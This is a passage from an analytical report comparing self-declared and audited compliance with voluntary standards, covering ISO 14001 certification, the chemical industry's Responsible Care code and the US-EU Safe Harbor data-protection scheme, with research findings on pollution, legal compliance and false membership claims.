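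Clients are one reason for the high share of verified firms. A manager at Ashland testified in the ZPR case that verification had become "almost mandatory" for firms that wanted institutional clients. Ashland sold verification, so she had an interest in that view, but the figures are consistent with it. The prescribed wording adds to the pressure, because an unverified firm must state in every GIPS report that it has not been verified, which may raise awkward questions when most of its competitors have been.

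Marketing cannot be the whole explanation, because asset owners don't compete for business, yet 20 of the 21 that claimed compliance (95%) were also verified. Their boards may want an outsider to confirm that the staff who manage the money are reporting the results fairly. However, 21 organisations is a small group and may be unusual.

Verification can also reduce the risk of an honest mistake. GIPS applies to the whole firm, which must also follow all the guidance and interpretations that CFA Institute publishes. A specialist who tests the firm's policies may find a breach before a regulator or client does. But verification protects only firms that act on the advice. ZPR ignored a warning about newsletters from its verifier, Ashland, and the court used that warning as evidence that Zavanelli knew his April 2009 claim was false.

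## ISO 14001: firms may declare compliance themselves but seek certificates

Most investment firms that claim to comply with GIPS also pay for optional verification. Users of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, may likewise declare compliance themselves, yet more than 670,000 certificates were in force in 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched the standard in 1996. It published the latest edition on 15 April 2026 and tried to limit new requirements, according to DNV's *ISO 14001 revision*.

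### What the standard requires

A firm that adopts ISO 14001 must run an environmental management system, the policies, responsibilities, records and checks it uses to manage its effects on the environment. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015) sets out the steps. If Norvale, the hypothetical packaging maker, adopted the standard, its managers would first decide which parts of the company the system covers. They would list those parts' effects on the environment, such as solvent fumes and waste water, and use their own criteria to decide which are significant. They would also have to find out which environmental laws apply and check whether Norvale obeys them.

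The managers would then set objectives, each with a deadline and a person responsible, and make them measurable where practicable. Norvale would have to make sure its staff were competent, prepare for emergencies such as a chemical spill, audit its own system at planned intervals and act on the results. Its top managers would review the whole system regularly.

ISO 14001 sets no limit on how much Norvale may pollute. Two organisations that do similar work can both conform, ISO's word for comply, even if their goals and technologies differ. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a firm must commit to meeting its legal obligations but need not fully comply with the law.

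Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. An outsider can quickly find out whether Norvale held an internal audit last year, but could argue at length about whether its criteria for a "significant" effect were sensible.

A firm may claim conformity with ISO 14001 only if it meets every requirement, though it may use parts of the standard without making a claim. As with GIPS, the firm can make this rule less demanding by choosing which parts of its organization to include. Norvale could apply the standard to one factory and leave out the others, as long as it covered everything that factory does. ISO uses the same basic structure for its other management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

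### Four ways to show compliance

ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the final draft of the latest edition, lists four ways a firm can show that it conforms. Norvale could assess itself and declare that it conforms. It could also ask a customer or another interested party to confirm its conformity, have an outsider confirm its self-declaration, or obtain a certificate from an outside body. ISO's 2004 edition listed the same four options.

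Only certification is publicly counted. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 676,232 certificates covering 1,176,389 sites at the end of 2024. The annual survey covers only certificates from accredited certifiers, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

Even the number of certificates is hard to track from year to year. *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, shows a fall from 529,853 in 2022 to 300,410 in 2023, but China's accreditation body did not take part in the 2023 survey.

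No one seems to have counted self-declarations. When about 15,000 organisations had registered their systems, Issues in Science and Technology reported that many more had adopted systems based on ISO's standards without registering them. *The case for applying ISO 14001*, from the British professional body IEMA, also reports that many more organisations apply the standard than hold accredited certificates. Neither gives a number, and an organisation that applies the standard has not necessarily declared that it meets every requirement. A great many firms clearly want certificates, but it is unclear what share of those claiming compliance have one.

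GDRC's *Urban Environmental Management* reports that some local governments and utilities do rely on self-declaration, and argues that the cost of certification may deter them. It adds that they answer to the public and have less need than a business to win customers. That may be part of the reason, but asset owners have paid for GIPS verification even though they have no customers to win.

### ISO 26000: guidance without requirements

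ISO also publishes a guide to social responsibility, ISO 26000, which covers subjects such as human rights, working conditions and the treatment of consumers. It contains recommendations but no requirements, and ISO says it is not intended for certification.

ISO 26000 contains no requirements for a firm to comply with, so a self-declaration of compliance would make no more sense than a certificate. A firm can truthfully say that it has used ISO 26000 as a guide. Like other vague claims, that statement carries little legal risk and gives readers little information. There seems to be no public count of how many firms make it. If declarations of full compliance with ISO 26000 are rare, the lack of an audit does not explain why.

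Some firms might have wanted more than ISO 26000 offers. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) found that trade relations helped ISO 14001 spread between countries in both the early and later phases, and considered what their results meant for social responsibility standards. If foreign customers also want proof of good working conditions, a supplier cannot use ISO 26000 to provide it.

### How certification works

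ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. A firm that wants a certificate hires a certifier, and the two agree which sites and activities to cover. *Proving Your Environmental Responsibility* (2026), by the certifier Bureau Veritas, lists two stages of audit before certification. The first typically checks whether the firm's documents are ready, and the second whether its staff follow them. Auditors usually return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Top 10* (2025).

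National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. In Italy, ACCREDIA attests to their competence and independence. Certifiers it accredited had certified 41,167 Italian sites by the end of 2025, up from 37,540 a year earlier, as Nisi and Nizzero report in *Number of UNI-EN-ISO 14001 certificates*. The accreditation bodies' international association, the IAF, closed on 1 January 2026 and now refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation.

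Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), cite an estimate that a firm pays $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site to set up a system and have an outsider audit it. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large sites spent about $1 million on average. Most of the money may go on the management system, which a self-declaring firm would need too.

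An audit can also uncover breaches of the law. About 25 US states protected firms that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in audits. Certification should have been more common in those states if fear of exposure was keeping many firms from seeking it, but Potoski and Prakash found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that firms weren't afraid, because the EPA opposed such protection and firms may not have trusted it.

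### Why firms with similar systems make different choices

A firm can run a sound management system without telling anyone. To learn why some firms also seek a certificate, Jiang and Bansal (2003), in *Seeing the Need for ISO 14001*, interviewed people in the Canadian pulp and paper industry, at firms with a certificate and firms with only a management system. Customers and social pressure often explained why a firm had a system, but less clearly why it sought a certificate.

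Two other conditions, which Jiang and Bansal call task visibility and impact opacity, helped to explain the difference. Task visibility is how easily outsiders can see a firm's operations, and impact opacity is how hard it is for them to see what those operations do to the environment. A company that fells trees beside a public road attracts attention, but passers-by cannot tell whether the forest will recover. A certificate gives the company something to show them. Jiang and Bansal concluded that certification added little to a firm's own system except outside recognition, credibility and legitimacy. Interviews in one industry cannot establish how common this is.

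King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, tested a related idea on a much larger scale, with 7,899 US manufacturing plants that produced enough toxic waste to have to report it to the government. Only 7% had obtained a certificate by 2002. King and colleagues judged whether a plant had a working management system by how it said it had found ways to cut waste, such as internal audits or a formal scheme for staff suggestions.

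By this measure, 3,300 of the plants already had a system before 1995. Even if every certified plant was among them, more than four in five never obtained a certificate. Their systems may not have met all of ISO's requirements, and the study did not record whether any declared compliance without a certificate.

King and colleagues then compared what predicted having a system with what predicted certification among plants that already had one.

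| Characteristic of the plant | Having a system | Getting a certificate, among plants with a system |
|---|---|---|
| Likely buyers are farther away | No clear link | More likely |
| Its industry exports more | No clear link | More likely |
| Long-term or ownership ties with buyers | Less likely on one of two measures | More likely |
| Supplies carmakers | No clear link | More likely |
| Stricter state environmental regulation | More likely | No clear link |
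| More toxic waste than similar plants | More likely | More likely |

Regulators can visit a plant and see how its managers run it, so they learn little from a certificate. Distant buyers have less information. Ford, GM and Toyota had announced that they would prefer certified suppliers, and plants that sold to carmakers were much more likely than other plants to get certified, even though they were no more likely to have an environmental management system.

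King and colleagues' measure of distance is rough because they did not know who each plant's customers were. They instead used the distance to the nearest plant in the industry that bought most of its kind of product. The link with exports was also weaker when they analysed all the years together. Still, other research is consistent with their findings. Delmas and Toffel (2008) note that firms often adopt ISO 14001 because customers ask for it or soon might, and Berliner and Prakash, in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, propose that firms use certificates to impress foreign customers and investors.

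Certification also saves buyers and suppliers from repeating the same work. If 40 customers each wanted to inspect Norvale's factories, one certificate they all trusted could replace 40 visits. A self-declaration would be cheaper still, but a customer worried enough to plan a visit would probably not accept one.

Consumers seem to matter less. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three managers of certified plants, and only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. All nine environmental regulators they spoke to recognised the standard as a sign of some commitment. One regulator called it the "gold standard" among such programmes but said that very few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass.

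### Whether certified plants pollute less

In 1996, some members of the committee behind the standard told the US Congress that certification would distinguish firms committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum. But King and colleagues found that certified plants produced modestly more toxic waste than other plants of similar size in the same industry, by about 0.18 of a standard deviation.

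King and colleagues suggest that certification does not work as a signal in Spence's sense, because the worst plants have the most to gain from a management system and the most need to show that they are trying. Plants with a system reduced their waste relative to similar plants in the following year. Certification had no significant further effect, though most certificates were too recent for the study to rule out an effect.

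Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, found a more favourable result. Among more than 3,000 US facilities, certified ones cut their emissions more than others did. The two findings are compatible, since a dirty plant can improve quickly and still be dirtier than its neighbours. King and colleagues point out that Potoski and Prakash did not separate the effect of certification from that of having a management system. If the system causes most of the improvement, a firm that self-declared honestly might improve just as much.

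All such comparisons are difficult because firms choose whether to get certified. Nemati (2019) notes that heavy polluters may seek certificates to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections. Certified firms could then pollute more than uncertified ones even if certification had reduced their pollution.

### Whether certified plants obey the law

In their study of legal compliance, Potoski and Prakash used records for 3,709 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act, of which 151 had certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which each facility was breaking clean air rules. Certified facilities did so 11.4% of the time on average and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

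Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time facilities spent in violation by about 25 days a year. This figure is larger because it adjusts for differences between the facilities that certified and those that did not. They first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, past violations, inspections, emissions and surroundings, and found that facilities with middling records were the most likely. They then estimated the effect of certification on violations, allowing for that likelihood and for earlier violations.

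The main version of this method assumes that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by making it more or less likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that American rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution, and they say the result holds without it. But the raw gap is only four days, so most of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model. Some facilities may also have been certified after many of the months in which their violations were counted.

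Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons for the improvement. A management system helps managers who break rules out of ignorance, and an outside audit discourages those who break them knowingly. Regulators and managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the audit guarded against shirking. But their study had no group of self-declaring facilities, so they could not test whether the audit made a difference.

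### When the firm pays its own auditor

Critics object that a certificate can be merely symbolic. A firm might follow its procedures fully without reducing pollution, which ISO's rules allow. Or it might neglect the procedures and get the certificate anyway, in which case the audit has failed.

Boiral (2007) found signs of the second problem in case studies of nine organisations, all of which had passed a certification audit. Managers' statements about ISO 14001 did not match what people in the organisations did, and the organisations adapted the standard to suit their own aims and constraints. Nine cases are too few to show how often this happens.

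Certifiers have a reason to be lenient because firms hire their own auditors, a practice Kline notes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. A certifier that refuses a certificate may lose years of fees from yearly visits and regular renewals, and the firm can try another certifier. China alone had 1,214 certification bodies of all kinds in 2025, with revenue of 59.1 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026). Competition might reward strict certifiers if buyers knew which ones were strict, but many buyers probably look only for the words "ISO 14001 certified".

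Accreditation is the main safeguard against lax certifiers, because a certifier that lost it would also lose much of the value of its certificates. But accreditors judge the certifier as a whole and do not normally repeat its audits of individual firms. A certifier's concern for its reputation may also help. ZPR's verifier eventually resigned over the firm's GIPS claim, but some auditors in the 1990s approved accounts that openly departed from IAS.

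Defenders of ISO 14001 can reply that certificates carry some information. King and colleagues found that certified plants were more likely than others to have a working management system. This counts against the idea that most certificates are meaningless, although the plants themselves reported whether they had such systems.

A 1% rise in a country's ISO 14001 certificates is associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP, according to preliminary research from the Standards Council of Canada described in EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026). Emissions per unit of GDP may be falling in countries where more firms certify for other reasons, such as a shift from heavy industry to services, and standards bodies have an interest in favorable findings about standards.

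None of these studies compared certifiers that firms chose and paid with certifiers that someone else assigned and paid, so they cannot show how much the payment matters. A customer that distrusts certifiers can inspect a supplier itself, as ISO allows, but then the customer pays for the check instead of the supplier.

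## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's code before and after outside audits

The main trade association for American chemical companies requires every member to subscribe to Responsible Care, the industry's environmental and safety code, whereas a firm that follows ISO 14001 can decide whether to tell anyone. Until the 2000s, members didn't have to let an outsider check whether they followed the code. But US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare members' releases with those of other firms.

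### Why the industry wrote a code

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that other chemical companies' shares also lost value. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a well-run company could do little to protect its own reputation.

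Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1989. It wanted to improve its members' conduct and the public's opinion of them, and to prevent stricter regulation.

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning with neighbours, distribution, and customers' use of products. They set out what firms should organise but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in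 its offices.

### Subscription without inspection

In the late 1990s, the association had about 180 member companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Each year, a member assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. At first, members had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a hired consultant saw individual companies' results (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*, 2002).

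A company that subscribed to Responsible Care therefore claimed less than a firm that says it complies with GIPS. Members promised to adopt the codes and report progress, so a company that had barely started could truthfully say it took part. A company that refused to subscribe would have lost the association's lobbying and other services.

The association gradually put more pressure on its members. In 1996, it gave them until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and it began naming the slowest companies to a board committee. Some companies reportedly resigned when board members and staff urged them to do more. In 2000, the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association maintained that it had never expelled a member.

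From the mid-1990s, members could also ask a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems. The team checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

### Members' pollution compared with other firms'

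King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because simply adding up pounds of pollution would have treated all chemicals as equally harmful. They based the weights on how large an accidental spill must be to trigger emergency reporting. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

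King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release in a year. Each plant's score showed how far its releases were above or below that amount. A plant that made industrial gases, which cause little pollution, would therefore not score well merely because plants that made synthetic fibres released more. They averaged each firm's plant scores and measured how the average changed from year to year.

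Members tended to be large, well-known firms that concentrated on chemicals. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms and to operate in dirtier branches of the industry.

Between 1990 and 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than other firms', by about 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. But that result relied on firms that joined or left the program during the period, and few did. Neither analysis showed that members improved faster.

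The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned outside critics' attention towards non-members. If so, the code reduced pollution outside the association, and this benefit would make the code look worse in a comparison of the two groups.

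King and Lenox reached the same findings when they replaced their toxicity weights with a measure of human toxicity from Purdue University, even though the two measures had a correlation of only 0.13.

The measure of plant size may be a bigger problem. Plants did not report their output, so King and Lenox measured size by the number of employees, which they estimated for earlier years partly from a production ratio that plants gave the government. Other researchers found this ratio unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Plants also reported their own releases, so if members reported more carefully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier than they were.

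### Allowing for firms' reasons to join

As with ISO 14001, firms that struggle to cut their pollution may be the most eager to join Responsible Care, so members' slow progress could be a reason for joining rather than a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

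Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a firm's decision to join Responsible Care that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow. If Dow joined, all its plants would come under the code, but the pressure in New Jersey would give it no direct reason to change its plant in Louisiana. For firms with only one plant, they used other influences, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

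On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the study were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year. At that rate, a plant that began with 100 units of pollution would release about 85 after four years. With 15.9% more, it would release about 98, so membership would have cancelled nearly all of the reduction.

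The method assumes that a firm's plants don't learn much from one another. If Dow used lessons from New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant, the comparison would be unreliable. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. The draft covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the published version, pollution relative to plant size was 15.1% higher, which is outside that range. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

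Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme improved members' safety. The industry created the code in response to an accident, so managers may have taken its safety rules more seriously than its pollution rules. A firm also bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, and neighbours are sure to notice it.

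The code also changed how companies dealt with outsiders. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized firms, all of which had begun to audit the safety practices of the carriers that moved their chemicals. Some of these firms still said that Responsible Care had little effect on their activities.

### Joining for cover and relaxing once inside

Economists distinguish two ways a programme like this can go wrong. In adverse selection, worse performers are more likely to join because membership improves their image or protects them from criticism. In moral hazard, firms make less effort after joining because membership protects them. For example, a chemical company accused of negligence could cite Responsible Care as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

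King and Lenox's finding that members polluted more than similar firms fits adverse selection. However, most members had not joined for the sake of the code. In the data for Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, 89% of the observations of members' plants came from firms that already belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they also polluted more than similar non-members. But the firms that left did too, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join.

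King and Lenox's results on improvement are consistent with moral hazard but cannot establish it, because the firms that joined may have found it harder to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger come closer to establishing it because they tried to control for firms' reasons for joining, but they could not observe why members polluted more. Managers may have relaxed because they felt protected, or regulators may have watched members less closely.

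In the draft's rough estimates, adverse selection explained most of the difference in pollution between members and other firms. Members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher in a simple comparison. After correcting for firms' reasons for joining, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant.

The National Ski Areas Association founded a similar programme for American ski resorts, Sustainable Slopes, in 2000. Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied its first years at resorts in the western US. Participants were more likely than other resorts to get poor marks on an environmental scorecard, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. The programme had 177 member resorts at the time, but no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties.

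The ski study is weaker evidence than the chemical studies because conservation groups compiled the scorecard and may have marked down resorts they disliked for other reasons. It also compared participants with other resorts rather than with their own earlier records, so it is consistent with adverse selection but cannot show that resorts relaxed their efforts after joining. The criticism does not seem to have deterred resorts. According to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*, more than 200 have now signed up, and they can use the programme's artwork and apply for grants.

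### Programmes that expelled members

US competition law limits how far rival companies can punish one another, so a trade association's strongest penalty is usually expulsion. But associations depend on their members' fees, and a company under pressure can resign.

Lenox reports that he and Nash compared four trade programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, while the less successful ones had no such history.

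Nash describes the rules of four programmes in these industries as they stood around 2000.

| Programme | Members | Compulsory for members of the association | Outside check | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical makers | Yes | Optional | Disclosure to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distributors | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper companies | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
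| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textile makers | No | None yet | Peer pressure |

Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion caused their different results, because they also differed in industry, rules and members' customers.

The chemical distributors used expulsion most visibly. Their association suspended several companies that missed a self-assessment deadline in 1992, though all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995, it expelled three that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. In 1998, it voted to require on-site audits, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them. It did not publish the expelled companies' names. All of these companies had refused or failed to take part in a check. Companies that took part but did badly had a year to correct the problems and then paid for a second audit.

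The distributors could be strict because their suppliers, the chemical makers, wanted proof of good practice. Responsible Care required the makers to audit the distributors they used, and one audit that every maker accepted could replace many, as with ISO 14001. The makers had joined Responsible Care mainly to reassure the public, which could not switch suppliers as easily as the makers could switch distributors.

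Expulsion also can't fully protect a reputation that firms share, because an expelled company can stay in business and the public may still blame the whole industry for its next accident. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that the majority's voluntary compliance may ultimately depend on forcing a minority of free riders to follow the code.

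The US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, put pressure on firms through the government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents, but note that it dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did and that those companies faced less competition.

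### The move to compulsory audits

The chemical association announced in 2002 that it would require every member to get certified by an independent auditor. It launched the system in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives several reasons for the change to outside audits. By 2002, US laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so taking part no longer distinguished a company much from its competitors. Outsiders had lost interest, and critics doubted that the association would ever expel a member. The association hoped that audits would make the programme more credible.

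Carmakers also wanted their suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates. The chemical association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford insisted on an independent audit. Academic criticism may have helped too. Andrew King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

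Auditors from accredited firms now visit a company's headquarters and a selection of its plants. They examine its system for managing pollution, safety, security, distribution and relations with its neighbours. The company must also show progress, but the standard sets no limit on its pollution. The company must renew its certificate every three years. It can choose a version of the standard that combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, so that one audit covers both.

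The association also requires members to disclose environmental information on its website. As of about 2000, no US trade association had required its members to publish their verification results.

Vidovic and colleagues compared toxic air releases from members' plants before and after 2005, using chemical plants that needed no audit to account for industry-wide changes. If members' average releases fell from 100 to 80 while the other plants' fell from 70 to 50, the estimated effect of certification would be zero, because both groups fell by 20. In the preliminary results, releases fell in both groups and remained higher at members' plants, and certification had no statistically significant effect on the difference.

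In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect of certification on accidents either. If the code had made members safer before 2005, auditors may have had less left to improve.

These results do not show that the audits were useless. About half the members had undergone a voluntary review by 2000, and all had known since 2002 that audits were coming. Any improvements they made in advance would have fallen in the "before" period and made the audits look less effective. Some members also had until the end of 2007, well into the "after" period, to finish their first audit.

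## The US-EU Safe Harbor: thousands of self-declarations, many of them false

Chemical companies subscribed to Responsible Care because their trade association required it. Safe Harbor, a data-protection scheme that ran from 2000 to 2015, attracted American companies because membership made it lawful for Europeans to send them personal data. By 2013, more than 3,200 firms were declaring each year that they followed its principles, and no outside audit was required.

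### The ban on sending data to America

The EU's Data Protection Directive, which took effect in October 1998, prohibited transfers of personal data to countries that did not protect privacy adequately by European standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *The U.S.–EU Safe Harbor Guide to Self-Certification*, 2009). The United States had no comprehensive privacy law, so a German manufacturer that wanted an American company to run its payroll needed some other legal basis for sending employees' names and salaries, such as a contract on EU-approved terms.

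Contracts did not suit every business. The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) gives the example of MasterCard, which dealt with thousands of banks.

Safe Harbor was a compromise between European privacy law and the American preference for self-regulation. The Commerce Department issued seven principles, and in July 2000 the European Commission decided that US firms following them protected data adequately. Firms had to tell people why their data was being collected, let them refuse to have it shared with third parties, and let them see and correct it. The other principles covered security, accuracy, transfers to other firms, and an independent way to resolve complaints.

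The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Safe Harbor Overview* called the scheme a simpler and cheaper way to comply with the directive. National authorities in Europe would either waive prior approval of data transfers or grant it automatically. In a July 2000 letter, the European Commission assured firms of these benefits from the day they notified the Commerce Department and publicly announced that they had taken the necessary steps.

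### How a firm certified itself

The payroll company would first have to make its practices comply with the seven principles. It would then publish a privacy policy stating that it followed them, and name an independent body to hear complaints. Because it handled employees' data, that body would have to be a panel of European data protection authorities.

Next, an officer of the company would sign a declaration to the Commerce Department describing the data the company received, its privacy policy and how it verified its compliance. The company could do the verification itself or hire an outside reviewer. It had to renew the declaration every year. If it left the scheme, it still had to apply the principles to any data it had received as a member and kept.

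The Commerce Department checked that each submission contained the required elements and published a list of members. From 2009, it also evaluated firms' privacy policies before letting them renew. But it did not fully evaluate what firms did with people's data. The World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found no evidence that the department had conducted any audit or significant review of the scheme since 2000.

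The Department of Commerce became stricter after pressure from Europe. It asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications in 2010, and 56% in the first eight and a half months of 2013. The share of first-time applicants that it never listed rose from 6% to 12%. Applicants are unlikely to have become so much worse in three years, so the department had probably accepted many inadequate policies before.

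Firms already on the Safe Harbor list had less to fear. The US Commerce Department had removed 323 of them by December 2011, nearly all because they had closed, merged, asked to leave or repeatedly failed to renew. The European Commission found no sign that the department had removed any firm for a breach uncovered by the department's own checks.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforced the scheme under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Once the payroll company publicly promised to follow the principles, breaking that promise could count as deception, as with ZPR's false claims about GIPS. Banks and telephone companies could not join because the FTC had no authority over them.

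The European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004) points out that, under this arrangement, the FTC could enforce only what a firm had publicly promised. A listed firm that published no privacy policy broke the scheme's rules but gave the FTC no promise to enforce. A firm with a vague policy likewise ran less risk than one that described its practices in detail, though both received the same legal benefit.

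The FTC told the European Commission in November 2013 that it could still enforce the promises in a firm's privacy policy after the firm let its Safe Harbor membership lapse.

### The European Commission's early reviews

The European Commission reviewed the scheme in 2002 and found that a substantial number of members were not open enough about their commitments or their privacy policies. For its 2004 review, it hired university researchers, who read the privacy policies of a random 10% of members, about 40 firms.

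A substantial minority of these firms had no visible policy, and relatively few had published one that reflected all seven principles. Some gave people no choice about whether the firm passed on their data, and others did not explain how to complain.

The researchers did not audit any firm. Audits would have taken a great deal of time and money, and the European Commission had no power to force American companies to accept them. In 2004, the Commission suggested that the absence of complaints might be some indication of compliance. This was weak evidence, because few Europeans knew they could complain and even fewer could see what an American firm was doing with their data. By 2013, the Commission had accepted that the lack of complaints did not show that the scheme was working.

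### The Galexia count

In *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, examined the whole public list. He downloaded all 1,597 entries on 17 October 2008, looked for each firm's privacy policy and searched it for references to Safe Harbor and complaints. He tested only the seventh principle, on enforcement and dispute resolution.

| Reason for removing entries | Removed | Left |
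|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, a test file and firms that collected no European data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Membership was not current | 462 | 1,109 |
| Policy was unreachable or did not mention Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| Policy did not properly identify a body to hear complaints | 279 | 646 |
| That body charged too much for ordinary consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Firm named a closed programme, or one it did not belong to | 34 | 505 |
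| Reader needed a password or had to ask for the policy | 151 | 354 |
| Firm used a misleading seal or claimed official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 348 firms, or 31% of current members, passed. Some of the tests are debatable. For example, Connolly failed firms that used the American Arbitration Association because its arbitrators charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus an administration fee of more than $900. The rules did require an "affordable" procedure, but a firm might honestly have thought that a well-known arbitration body qualified. Even if Connolly had accepted the expensive arbitrators and the policies that readers had to request, at most 606 firms, or 55%, would have passed this basic test of one principle.

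Connolly did not test how firms handled data, so a firm may have treated people's data better or worse than its policy suggested. Some policies contained almost no information. The shortest was a single sentence, in which the firm said that its privacy measures exceeded the scheme's requirements.

He also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be current members. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest went back to June 2003. Many of the firms may have forgotten to renew or to update their websites, but a European customer who relied on the claim would still have been misled.

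Private seal programmes, such as TRUSTe, did not reliably catch such claims, and listed 36 of the 206 as current Safe Harbor members. Another 24 organisations said that the Commerce Department or the EU had certified them, although firms in the scheme certified themselves. The department had recently added to the confusion by issuing a "certification mark" for members' websites. Only 13 of the 26 firms that displayed it passed Connolly's test.

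Galexia counted false membership claims again in 2013 and found 427. Genuine membership had grown faster than false claims, so the rate had fallen from about 19 false claims per 100 current members to 13. Galexia told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but non-compliance and false claims remained high. Connolly estimated that more than 30% of members still gave no information about dispute resolution in their website policies.

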